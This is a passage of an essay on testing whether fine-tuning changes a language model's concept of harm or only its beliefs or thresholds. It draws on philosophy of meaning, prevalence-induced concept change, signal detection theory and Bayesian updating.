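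Inferentialists go further and hold that a word has its meaning because of the inferences speakers draw with it. In the usual example, from logic, understanding "and" is partly being disposed to infer "Mary ate the apple" from "Mary ate the apple and the pear". For "harm", the corresponding inferences would run from injuries and losses to harm, and from harm to reasons, apologies and compensation. If these inferences fix the meaning, the word's meaning can't change while they all stay the same.

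But if every inference helped determine what a speaker means by "harm", as in Quine's holism, every new belief would change that meaning and there would be nothing left to test. Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, describes a way to restrict the claim to inferences that a thinker finds "primitively compelling", meaning compelling without support from other beliefs. "It broke her arm, so it harmed her" is plausibly one of these, but the inference from a harsh review to harm isn't, because it needs a belief about what reviews do.

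### Experts who reject the obvious

If accepting certain sentences is part of understanding a word, nobody who understands the word can refuse to accept them. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks no sentences are like this. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he imagines two competent English speakers who won't accept "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter believes that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F, and a website has convinced him that foxes are a hoax. Stephen believes that borderline cases of a word make sentences neither true nor false, and that some distant ancestors of today's foxes were borderline vixens. Both have strange theories, but they learned English like everyone else, and it would be odd to tell them to look up "vixen" in a dictionary.

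Boghossian replies with the example of an expert called Vanna, who gives up the inference from "A and B" to "A" because she thinks it fails in quantum mechanics. She sees why people conclude that Mary ate the apple, and she rejects the rule only after weighing everything she knows. She therefore still finds the inference compelling when she considers it alone, which is all the theory requires.

Williamson answers that Vanna could eventually lose even the disposition to accept the inference, as people lose other habits. She would still remember what accepting it was like, and could explain to others why she thinks they are mistaken. Boghossian thinks this assumes the point in dispute, that she still has the concept. If she cannot see why anyone would find the inference about the apple tempting, except through indoctrination, he finds it unclear whether she means the same thing by "and". He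 does not think this calls her expertise into question. In Einstein's special relativity, "simultaneous" stands for a relation among two events and a frame of reference, where it used to stand for a relation between two events alone. The word came to express a different concept without any confusion on Einstein's part.

Boghossian also argues that if theory plays no part in persuading us that Vanna still understands "and", we should be able to describe a child who learns the word for the first time, masters it, and never finds the inference about the apple at all plausible. He doubts that anyone can describe such a child.

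A tester can use the distinction by asking about each inference twice, once telling the model to consider it alone and once telling it to take everything into account. A model that changes only its second answer has more likely adopted a new theory than a new concept. If asked whether it still sees the appeal of the old inference, a model gives weaker evidence than Vanna would, because language models can explain the appeal of almost any view that people have written about.

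The test also relies on a weaker claim than the one Williamson attacks. According to *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, his target is the claim that people necessarily understand a word if and only if they accept the relevant sentences. This is only one way to spell out the idea that understanding involves acceptance. The clear-case test requires only that speakers who keep a concept usually keep most of its central inferences. Boghossian suggests something similar when he allows that mastery of a word may require only one of several clusters of inferences, with no single inference common to all. A test with forty inferences about harm can therefore still work if a speaker who keeps the concept rejects one or two of them.

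An example by Paolo Casalegno, which Boghossian discusses, separates verdicts on cases from inferences. Mary has a disability that prevents her from drawing any inference, but she can look at a scene and correctly report that the box is red and the book is blue. Casalegno thinks she knows what "and" means. Boghossian objects that someone like this would hardly have full mastery of the word, and that it is hard to construct a similar example for "if". He also suggests that describing scenes correctly may be one of the abilities that make up mastery, alongside inference. If he is right, a word's role includes verdicts on cases, and a test of inferences alone would miss part of it.

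### Arthritis in the thigh

The arthritis patient in Burge's (1979) *Individualism and the mental* is a harder case for the test, because his verdicts and inferences do change together. He has many correct beliefs about arthritis, for example that his hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. But he also thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, until his doctor tells him that it affects only the joints. He is surprised, accepts the correction, and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

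Before the visit, the patient would have applied "arthritis" to an inflamed thigh muscle, and would not have inferred from "She has arthritis" that a joint was affected. Afterwards, he would not apply the word to the muscle, and he would make the inference. Under the clear-case test, this would count as a changed concept, although on Burge's view only a belief has changed.

To support this, Burge imagines the same man in a different community. His body, his experiences and the words he says are the same up to the moment he reports his fear. But in this community, the standard use of "arthritis", among doctors and in dictionaries, also covers various ailments outside the joints. The word therefore doesn't mean arthritis there, and the man has no beliefs about arthritis. Since the two men differ only in their surroundings, Burge concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on how other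 people use words.

The two men would give identical answers to any questionnaire before the visit, so if Burge is right, a tester cannot tell from answers alone which concept a speaker has. This matters less when comparing two versions of a model, because the same community of English speakers surrounds both. But the comparison can still produce the same false alarm as in the patient's case. A tester can look for such cases by asking the earlier version how it would take a correction: "If doctors and dictionaries apply this word only to joints, were you mistaken, or do you use the word in your own way?" Burge's patient would say that he was mistaken. If a model says the same and its later usage agrees with everyone else's, it has arguably come to understand its old concept better.

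It is less clear who could correct someone about a value term. The patient accepts his doctor's correction at once, but few people would defer to an expert who told them that hurt feelings are not harm.

### Robot cats

In Putnam's example of the robot cats, people give up a central inference but keep their verdicts on clear cases. If they found out that cats are robots, they would stop inferring "It's an animal" from "It's a cat". But they would still call the creature on the sofa a cat, and they would probably say they had discovered something surprising about cats. This conflicts with a traditional view that Putnam (1970) criticizes in *Is semantics possible*. On that view, the meaning of a word like "lemon" is a list of properties, and it is an analytic truth that lemons have each of them. If being an animal were on the list for "cat", nobody could discover that cats are robots without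 changing the meaning of the word.

The dissertation *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990) raises a puzzle about Putnam's example. Followers of Kripke hold that cats are necessarily animals. Putnam can agree if his claim that cats might be robots is only about what we could find out. But we already know that cats are not robots, so it is hard to see how we could still find out that they are. A tester doesn't have to solve this puzzle, because the test only needs to establish what speakers would go on calling a cat.

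Putnam's example shows the advantage of requiring both kinds of answer to change. The inference to "animal" fails, but the verdicts on clear cases stay the same, so the test does not count the concept as changed. It would give the same result for Williamson's Peter. If he were asked to imagine a female fox crossing the road, he would call it a vixen, even though he thinks no such animal exists. A test based only on which sentences someone accepts would wrongly count both cases as new concepts.

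### When definitions, verdicts and use come apart

Asking a language model for a definition before and after the change is unreliable, though it may seem simpler. An early experiment on editing concepts shows why. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tried to make four openly available models define 452 concepts as something else, for example "publisher" as a very tall building. They then asked the models whether known instances, such as Victoria University Press, still belonged to the category.

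After fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 100% on predicting the wording of the new definitions. When it wrote definitions freely and the new meaning came from a related category, 366 of the 452 were closer to the new definition than to the old one. But the share of instances it still placed in the original category fell by less than one percentage point. ROME and MEMIT, two techniques that locate and alter selected weights in the model, lowered that share by 31 to 36 points, but most verdicts still did not change.

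By the clear-case test, the fine-tuned model had learned to recite a new definition but kept its old concept. These were small models from 2023 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues edited only concrete concepts, not abstract ones such as rules and emotions. A current model might well adjust its verdicts on harm to fit a new definition, so a tester would have to check whether it had.

Definitions and verdicts can also conflict in unedited models. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples on average, where guessing would misclassify half. They also failed about 40% of the tasks that required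 them to produce an example under constraints or edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme and recognized that they didn't.

The name "potemkin understanding" alludes to villages with elaborate fronts and nothing behind them. Mancoridis and colleagues explain the problem by asking what justifies any short test of a concept. Let an interpretation f assign 1 to each string that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to each string that isn't, let f\* be the correct interpretation, and let F_h be the set of interpretations that humans might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which the following holds:

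if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Keystones exist for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions exposes the mistake. A model's interpretation may fall outside F_h, in which case the model can answer every question in S correctly and still go wrong elsewhere in ways that no human would.

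This is a smaller problem when comparing versions than in an exam, because the tester wants to know whether the model's concept has changed, and a peculiar concept can stay the same. But the tester still relies on a sample. If a model's concept of harm changed only for cases that no person would think of including, both lists would miss the change. Longer lists may not help much. When Mancoridis and colleagues required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, their predictions of whether a model would answer ten further questions correctly improved only slightly.

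Some models may not have started with one stable concept. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it was an example. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves about 30% of the time. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so only about 2% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 misclassified the researchers' examples almost as often as the other models did. It may have had consistent concepts that differed from the experts', although the examples it wrote may also have been easier to judge.

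Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The procedure is still useful as a preliminary check. Before any change, the earlier version can write twenty examples of harm and twenty of harmless events, then sort them in fresh conversations. If its sorting contradicts its original labels for a third of the examples, a later shift of ten points in its verdicts is very weak evidence of a real change.

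### Hiding the purpose of the question

Speakers may also adopt a new usage for a few minutes because they can tell what the questioner wants to hear. In *Conceptual Revision in Action*, Landes and Reuter (2025) developed what they call the masked time-lagged method to reduce this problem in studies of people. In the first session, participants read a short explanation of why Pluto is not a planet or why birds are dinosaurs. Between about two hours and three days later, they received an apparently unrelated survey from a different account, with one question on the topic and four fillers. The researchers compared the answers of 548 people who took part in both sessions with those of 361 people who took only the second survey.

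In the survey, each participant sorted items into categories, completed a sentence such as "Dinosaurs are ...", or listed three features that came to mind. In the sorting task, the reading led many more people to reject Pluto as a planet or accept a seagull as a dinosaur. In the open-ended tasks, people who had read about Pluto were around 20 percentage points less likely to describe it as a planet, but those who had read about birds were not significantly less likely to describe dinosaurs as extinct.

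Landes and Reuter discuss the objection that they changed only participants' beliefs. They adopt a psychological theory on which a person's concept is the information that comes to mind quickly and automatically, whatever the context. Someone may know that France's longest border is with Brazil, because of French Guiana, but if this doesn't come to mind when they read "France", it isn't part of their concept of France. Landes and Reuter concede that the sorting task may measure only knowledge of scientific facts. Another possibility is that participants gained a technical sense of the word alongside the everyday one, just as a tomato is a fruit in botany but not in cooking. They think the feature lists are harder to explain as a change in belief alone.

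How convincing this is depends on what we mean by a concept. Isaac (2021), in *Which Concept of Concept for Conceptual Engineering?*, distinguishes the psychological notion from a philosophical one, on which concepts are components of thoughts and refer to things. If "extinct" no longer comes to mind when someone thinks of dinosaurs, their concept has changed in the psychological sense. But they may still mean the same thing by "dinosaur" and have learned that birds are dinosaurs.

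Landes and Reuter point out that astronomers explicitly redefined "planet", whereas "dinosaur" still means roughly the members of one evolutionary group. In terms of meaning, the lesson about Pluto therefore taught a new concept, while the lesson about birds taught a new fact. Only the new concept changed answers in all three tasks. This is close to what the clear-case test would predict, though free associations are not quite inferences. The comparison also uses only one pair of words, and they differ in other ways. In a later survey of 180 people, 49% of those asked about Pluto agreed that it is technically not a planet, while 16% of those asked about eagles agreed that they are technically dinosaurs. So the participants who read about Pluto had probably heard much of it before.

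To adapt the method to a fine-tuned model, a tester can mix the questions about harm with unrelated ones and word them differently from the training examples. Waiting a few days doesn't help, because the model's weights stay the same between conversations. If a long conversation caused the change, starting a new one would undo it, so the tester has to stay in the same conversation, talk about something else for a while, and then mention that Ana lost at chess.

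## What if only the borderline cases move?

A word can come to cover more borderline cases while its clear cases stay the same. Suppose an earlier version of a model counts an injury as harm only if it hurts for about a week, and a later version counts anything that hurts for two days. Both versions count a broken arm as harm and a friendly greeting as harmless, and both infer that there is a reason against whatever does harm. The clear-case test therefore detects no change. But given the same description of a bruise that aches for three days, only the later version counts it as harm, which is enough for a change of meaning by Carnap's criterion.

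However, many things besides meaning can change a judge's verdict on a bruise, such as how many serious injuries the judge has seen lately.

### When blue dots become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 colored dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For the first 200 trials, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range. This share then fell in steps to 6% for some students and stayed at 50% for the others. The students whose share stayed at 50% answered the same way at the end as at the start, but those who saw fewer blue dots came to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Their answers changed for dots in the middle of the range and hardly at all for dots at its ends.

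Levari and colleagues then tried to get rid of this effect, which they call prevalence-induced concept change. They told 39 students in advance how the number of blue dots would change, but the effect still appeared. In another study, with 91 students, they asked some to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again. They gave others the same instruction and also offered $10 to the five most consistent. Compared with students who got neither, the estimated effect was about 30% smaller in those who got both, but larger in those who got only the instruction. A sudden drop in blue dots had a similar effect to a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer dots blue.

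Faces gave the same result. As threatening faces became rare among 800 computer-generated ones, students began to classify more neutral faces as threats.

The last study is the closest to a test of a value term. Acting as members of an ethics board, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using average scores that online raters had given them beforehand. In one ambiguous proposal, participants would receive a plant as a natural remedy for itching, although the plant causes itching. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at the start. A test that used only clear cases of "unethical" would probably have missed this change.

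### When the effect appears

Radiologists and airport screeners tend to make the opposite mistake and miss rare targets. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback can account for the difference. They analyzed the answers of 51 people who judged the color of dots online, once with feedback after each answer and once without. In both sessions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People then called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it.

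Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they rarely press the "blue" key, so they suspect they have become too strict. With feedback, they can see that more of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become stricter. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, the category again widened without feedback, but not for people who had just done the session with feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, reports a similar effect of feedback when people search for a letter T among Ls. When Ts were rare, people missed more of them if they got feedback and reported more that weren't there if they didn't.

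The range of cases also matters. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a later study by Levari that made one category rarer but also extended its range, so that ambiguous cases kept their relative position. This reduced or removed the effect. The result supports range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge a case by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and how it ranks among the other cases. Albrecht and Spektor note that it is unclear whether the effect outlasts the sequence of cases that caused it. If it doesn't, the term "concept change" overstates the effect.

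The effect also varies between people. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* reports that older adults are less sensitive to it than younger ones, perhaps partly because they tend to repeat their previous response. The effect also depends on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor cite work by Devine and colleagues in which changing the prevalence of thin bodies biased young women's judgments of body size, while young men's judgments shifted with the prevalence of muscular bodies but not of thin ones.

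Albrecht and Spektor also looked for the effect in a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes its inputs in sequence. They trained it to sort 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 into a lower and an upper category, with the boundary at about 0.5. The first 500 numbers were evenly spread, but 90% of the rest came from the lower half. On a test set with the same imbalance, the network correctly classified 61% of the numbers in the rare upper category and practically all of those in the common lower one. This bias toward the common category is the reverse of what people show without feedback.

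They conclude that learning from a sequence isn't enough to produce the human effect. But the training supplied the correct label for every number, which is a form of feedback, and people who get feedback also shift toward the common category. The network was also tiny, so it is weak evidence of how a language model would behave. If fine-tuning on labeled posts works the same way, a moderation model trained on mostly harmless posts would call fewer borderline posts harmful, not more.

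### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam described a slower change of this sort in *Concept creep* (2016). He argued that psychology's concepts of harm and pathology have spread both to milder cases and to new kinds of case. "Bullying" would spread in the first way if people used it for a single unkind remark, and in the second if they extended it from schoolchildren to managers and their staff.

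Levari and colleagues cite Haslam's paper and list abuse, bullying, mental disorder, trauma, addiction and prejudice among the concepts that have expanded. Their own example is "aggression". A 1960 Webster's dictionary defined it as an unprovoked attack or invasion, but today it can include making too little eye contact or asking people where they are from. This contrast suggests that the concept widened, but a short dictionary entry doesn't record everything speakers would have called aggressive in 1960. To establish that it widened, one would need to know whether people at the time would have called making too little eye contact aggressive.

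The experiments offer a possible mechanism for part of the change. If attacks become rarer, milder behavior may look aggressive by comparison. But the experiments took place in single sessions, and Haslam's claim concerns decades. They also varied each stimulus along one scale, from purple to blue or from ethical to unethical, so they provide little evidence about how a word spreads to a new kind of case.

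People may also start using a word more widely because their beliefs have changed. For example, they may have started to call bullying traumatic because they learned that it often causes lasting psychological damage. A history of usage can't rule this out unless it also tracks what people believed about the effects of bullying.

### A lower threshold for saying "yes"

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, gives another way to interpret the results with the dots and the proposals. It assumes that a judge gets some evidence from each case and says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. A judge may say "yes" more often because the threshold has dropped or because the judge now gets more evidence from the same cases.

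To separate these, we need a set of cases with reference labels. The hit rate H is the share of positive cases to which the judge says "yes", and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of negative cases to which the judge says "yes". Let z convert a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

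- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- Criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

Sensitivity measures how well the judge tells the two groups apart. The criterion measures where the threshold lies, and a negative value means the judge says "yes" readily.

Suppose a panel of people sorts 200 descriptions of minor injuries into 100 that count as harm and 100 that don't. Three versions of a model then judge them, with these invented results:

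| Version | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Later, with a lower threshold | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Later, with a changed sense of the cases | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

For the version with a lower threshold, z(0.93) is about 1.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. So d′ = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, as before, and c = −½ × (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. This version tells the two groups apart as well as the earlier one, but answers "yes" more readily.

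The last version has just as many false alarms, so a tester who looked only at the panel's harmless cases would see the same apparent widening. But it also misses more of the cases the panel counts as harm. Perhaps it now classifies cases by how loudly the injured person complains instead of how long the pain lasts.

When a word spreads to a new kind of case, the result is mixed. If half of the harmless descriptions were about hurt feelings, and only these got more "yes" answers, the overall rates might be 84% hits and 31% false alarms. Then d′ would fall to 1.5 and c to −0.25, although nothing had changed for injuries. A tester should therefore calculate both measures separately for each kind of case.

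Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ and c because they thought questions like "Is this dot blue?" have no objectively correct answer. Lyu and colleagues split the color range in half and counted one half as blue so that they could calculate both. They found that d′ stayed largely the same, while c moved toward "yes" without feedback and toward "no" with it. A shifted threshold therefore fits the evidence on dots well.

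But a lower threshold doesn't settle whether the concept has changed. A radiologist who starts to report fainter shadows still has the same concept of a tumor. She is unsure what the shadow is, and now needs less evidence to report it. A model that judges a fully described bruise has no such uncertainty. If it now calls the bruise harm when it previously didn't, it is deciding only whether the word "harm" covers the bruise, and by Carnap's criterion that is part of the word's meaning. The exception is a model that has merely learned to say "yes" more often because training penalized a missed harm more than a false alarm.

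A behavioral sign that the cases themselves had come to seem different would help, but such signs are hard to find even in people. Some researchers have proposed that a manipulation changes perception if it shifts the point at which people are least confident and slowest to answer. Chen and Rahnev tested this in *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, using a task with nothing to perceive differently. Participants saw a number such as 138 and guessed which of two overlapping distributions it came from, after a cue about which was more likely or paid better. The proposed signs of changed perception appeared anyway. So a model's reported confidence probably can't show on its own whether a bruise now seems worse to it.

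Versions of a language model can differ in sensitivity as well as threshold. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with the assistants developed from them by further training. The assistants were less sensitive, by 0.34 on average, when judging whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Some models' answers ranked the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts, which no shift of threshold can produce.

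The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally within both groups. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that it varied unequally in all three language models judging factual claims. When it varies unequally, d′ can change somewhat even if only the threshold moves. Cacioli also found that temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, affected both sensitivity and criterion, so a tester should keep it the same for both versions.

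### Neighboring cases change a model's verdicts

Language models, like people, can judge a case differently depending on the cases around it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked models how relevant documents were to a search query. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same fairly relevant documents lower scores after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones. One Llama model did the reverse with longer lists.

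Verdicts on harm also change with the other items a model grades at the same time. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small open models grade 2,000 social-media comments for harm, one at a time and in random batches of 25. Moving a comment to a different batch changed 13% to 16% of the decisions, while trivial changes such as rewording the instruction altered at most 7%. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when grading them one at a time and 31% when grading them in batches.

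Gemma-4 still separated hateful comments from others about equally well when it saw them in batches. Xie and Alanwar found that the chance of a hateful comment getting a higher harm score than a non-hateful one was 0.83 when comments were shown alone and 0.84 in batches. Batching seems to have mostly changed this model's threshold. A tester who showed the earlier version single comments and the later version batches could easily mistake this change for a narrower concept of harm.

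The effect is larger for unclear cases. When the same models rated reviews with one to five stars, a new batch changed only 3% to 4% of decisions about whether a review was positive. *AMEL* (2026) likewise reports that earlier messages in a conversation shift models' judgments more on ambiguous items. Preventing influence from neighboring items therefore matters most for graded cases.

### Graded cases, a fixed mix and random order

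To find a shift in borderline cases, a tester can add a series of graded cases. For injuries, ten descriptions might differ only in how long the pain lasts, from an hour to six months. The tester asks both versions of the model about each description many times and plots the share of "yes" answers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* recommends measuring the point where the curve crosses 50%, which corresponds to the criterion, and the slope, which corresponds to sensitivity. In the example at the start of this section, the crossing point would move from about seven days to two. Separate series for hurt feelings and lost money would show whether the model now applies the word to a new kind of case.

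Both versions of the model should see the same mix of mild and serious cases. The safest way to ensure this is to put each case in its own fresh prompt, as Xie and Alanwar advise for ambiguous items, so the model has no other cases to compare it with. If a long conversation caused the change, the tester can copy the conversation for each case and ask about only that case at the end.

When a tester has to use batches to save money, random order prevents the same mild case from always following a serious one, but it doesn't remove every distortion. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 67% of those that came right after an acceptance. Li and Ding show that shuffling and averaging can still identify the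 best proposal, but can misstate the difference between two groups of proposals no matter how many times the test is repeated. An earlier verdict affects a borderline proposal more than an obvious one, so the error in the average differs between the groups. Comparing borderline with clear cases of harm carries the same risk. Li and Ding recommend a statistical model that estimates the effect of earlier verdicts along with the quality of each item.

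If the crossing point still moves under these conditions, the tester can check what the model infers from its new verdicts. If a later version calls the three-day bruise harm and also infers that whoever caused it owes an apology, it is more likely to have widened its concept than a version that only answers "yes" more often.

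## Does the change follow the evidence?

If a model calls harsh reviews harmful because studies link them to lasting illness, its confidence should fall when we tell it that the researchers invented their data, and rise again if we show it a better study that finds the same link. If the model has only widened its concept of harm, neither piece of news should affect its confidence. Its verdicts on clear cases must stay the same throughout the test. If it also stops counting a broken arm as harm when we tell it about the invented data, something other than a belief about reviews has changed.

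The philosopher Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, distinguishes evidence that opposes a belief from evidence that undermines the grounds for it. If someone thinks she sees a bison, a reliable report that no bison live in the area opposes her belief, while learning that her eyesight is unreliable undermines its grounds. For the review, a large new study that finds no illness opposes the belief, and a report of fraud undermines its grounds. After the report of fraud, the model's confidence should return roughly to where it was before the model read the studies. The new study could push it below that level. If confidence falls by the same amount whatever the tester says, the model may be reacting to being contradicted and paying little attention to the reasons.

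### Beliefs that resist evidence

The test assumes that beliefs can respond to evidence. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues that a mental state which can't respond isn't a belief at all. On this "revisability view", anyone who has strong, undefeated evidence against one of her beliefs is able to revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has. She may have little inclination to do so, and the revision may be as involuntary as falling asleep. The argument is short:

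1. Anyone with such evidence against a belief has a rational obligation to revise it, though other obligations may outweigh this one.
2. Nobody has a rational obligation to revise a mental state unless her existing mechanisms and skills allow it.
3. So anyone with such evidence against a belief is able to revise it.

In support of the second premise, Helton points out that we don't call people irrational for ignoring evidence in a language they can't read.

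The obvious objection is that some people seem to have beliefs they can't give up. Helton imagines Sheryl, who learned from good evidence that the farmer's market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view. She sees flyers for the new Sunday market, hears about it from friends and even wanders into it, but she still turns up to shop every Friday. Helton accepts that Sheryl's view is not a belief and suggests that it is a supposition or a pretense.

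To make this claim seem less strange, Helton argues that the usual signs of belief can occur without it. A self-deceived man may sincerely say that his husband is faithful without believing it. Someone pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretense, and a geometry student draws conclusions from a supposition she means to refute. These examples show that no single sign is enough to establish belief. It is harder to show that Sheryl, who shows all the signs, believes nothing about Fridays, and many readers will find it more natural to say that she has a belief she cannot change.

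Clinical delusions raise the same problem with real people. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, describes a patient who claimed that his hand belonged to his doctor. When the doctor asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands, the patient replied that since the doctor had three arms, the doctor must have three hands. Some philosophers conclude that delusions aren't beliefs. Others, including Lisa Bortolotti, count delusions as beliefs and conclude that a belief need not respond to evidence.

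Flores rejects a premise that both sides share, that people can't respond to evidence about their delusions. Someone who can run ten kilometers in under 40 minutes may fail to do so when she is tired or injured. Similarly, Flores argues, patients can respond to evidence, but strange perceptual experiences, motives and cognitive biases mask this capacity. Dutta (2025), in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, also argues that delusions are beliefs, but grants that they strongly resist evidence.

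Helton cites a study of attitudes to drugs that enhance mental performance. Participants who chose which argument to read tended to pick one they already agreed with, and their views hardly changed. When the researchers encouraged people to read an opposing argument, their views became more moderate. A model's ability to revise its beliefs can be masked too, so a tester who sees no revision should vary the conditions before concluding that none is possible, for example by stating the evidence more directly or letting the model reason for longer. Training that rewards a model for standing by its answers could act as a mask, and implanted beliefs may resist challenge for this or other reasons.

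Helton extends the view to artificial minds, saying we should hold fixed the mechanisms typical of that kind of mind. It is unclear how this applies to a language model whose verdict can be changed by further fine-tuning but not by anything in a prompt. The verdict might count as revisable, since fine-tuning is how a model learns. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which looks more like giving Sheryl surgery than showing her a flyer.

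The test is therefore more informative when the verdict changes than when it doesn't. A verdict that weakens and strengthens with the relevant facts is good evidence of a belief about those facts, but an unchanged verdict may reflect a new concept, a belief that is hard to change, or trained caution.

### Asking the earlier version in advance

A tester who has saved an earlier version of the model can also predict how much its verdict should change, using the conditionalization rule that Chalmers turned into a criterion for conceptual change. *Quinean Updates*, a reply to Chalmers, argues that his criticism of Quine fails, but a tester can use the rule without settling that dispute.

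Let S be the sentence "A truthful but harsh review harms its author", and let E summarize what the training documents reported. The procedure is:

1. Write E in plain words that don't include "harm", such as "In several large studies, authors who received harsh reviews were far more likely to develop a lasting illness."
2. Ask the earlier version for its confidence in S, and then for its confidence in S on the supposition that E is true.
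3. Ask the later version for its confidence in S without mentioning E.
4. Ask both versions how confident they are in E, and put the clear cases to both.

Each question should go to a fresh conversation, several times. These invented results compare two sets of training documents:

| Confidence in S | Documents report lasting illness | Documents report one bad evening |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.10 | 0.10 |
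| Earlier version, supposing the reports are true | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Later version | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the documents report illness, the later version's answer matches the one the earlier version gave when asked to suppose the reports were true, which points to a changed belief. When they report only that harsh reviews spoil an author's evening, supposing this barely changes the earlier version's answer, because it doesn't count a bad evening as harm. The later version's answer of 0.80 then points to a changed concept or a failure of reasoning.

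Further questions can help to separate these. Suppose the later version's confidence that harsh reviews cause illness has also risen, from 0.05 to 0.75, although no document mentioned illness. It has drawn an unsupported conclusion, and its concept of harm may be unchanged. If its confidence is still 0.05, and it now says that an hour's sulk over a lost chess game is harm, its concept has probably widened.

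A match can also mislead, because the later version might have reached 0.80 by widening its concept, without using the studies of illness. The tester can check this by asking the later version to suppose that the studies were fraudulent. Its confidence should drop to about 0.10 if its verdict depends on the studies, but stay near 0.80 if its concept has widened.

The model may also believe the studies only in part. An extension of the rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey covers this case. Its prediction for the later version is:

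cr2(S) = cr1(S|E) × cr2(E) + cr1(S|not E) × (1 − cr2(E))

The tester now needs only cr1(S|not E), the earlier version's confidence in S on the supposition that E is false. The tester can ask for it or calculate it. Suppose the earlier version gives E a credence of 0.05. Then the possibility that E is true contributes 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 of its 0.10 credence in S. The other 0.06 comes from the possibility that E is false, which has a credence of 0.95, so cr1(S|not E) is 0.06 / 0.95, or about 0.06.

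If the later version's credence in E is 0.9, the formula predicts 0.73 for S, close to the observed 0.80. If its credence in E is only 0.5, the formula predicts 0.43, so the studies explain only about half of the rise.

We can use the same arithmetic to check for poor reasoning before training. Suppose the earlier version assigns a probability of 0.10 to S, 0.80 to S supposing E, and 0.50 to E. These answers are inconsistent, because the probability of S must be at least 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. If the earlier version often makes such errors, a mismatch after training is weak evidence of a new concept.

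Older models made many errors of this general kind. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, gave about 30 models premises followed by new information that sometimes called for withdrawing an earlier conclusion. The models were generally poor at this, and those that were better at updating often did worse when no update was necessary. Current models reason far better, but a tester should still include information that shouldn't change the answer, such as a study of review length. Otherwise a model that changes its answer after reading anything would look responsive to evidence.

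Asking a model how confident it is also reveals more than asking for "yes" or "no". In one part of their study of long conversations, Geng and colleagues had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds. Relevant facts changed 72.7% of GPT-5's yes-or-no positions, and appeals to values changed 60.8%. But on a 0-to-100 agreement scale, appeals to values moved GPT-5 further, by an average of 35.6 points compared with 29.4 for facts. The two measures can differ because a small change in confidence can flip an answer that was near the middle, while a large change can leave the answer the same.

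### Reading a claim is not the same as training on it

The procedure compares a version of the model that supposes E within one prompt with a version that was trained on many documents. Helton's account of supposition gives some reason to expect similar answers, since it holds that whatever we can infer from a set of beliefs we can also infer from matching suppositions. But the answers could differ for several reasons even if the concept of harm never changed.

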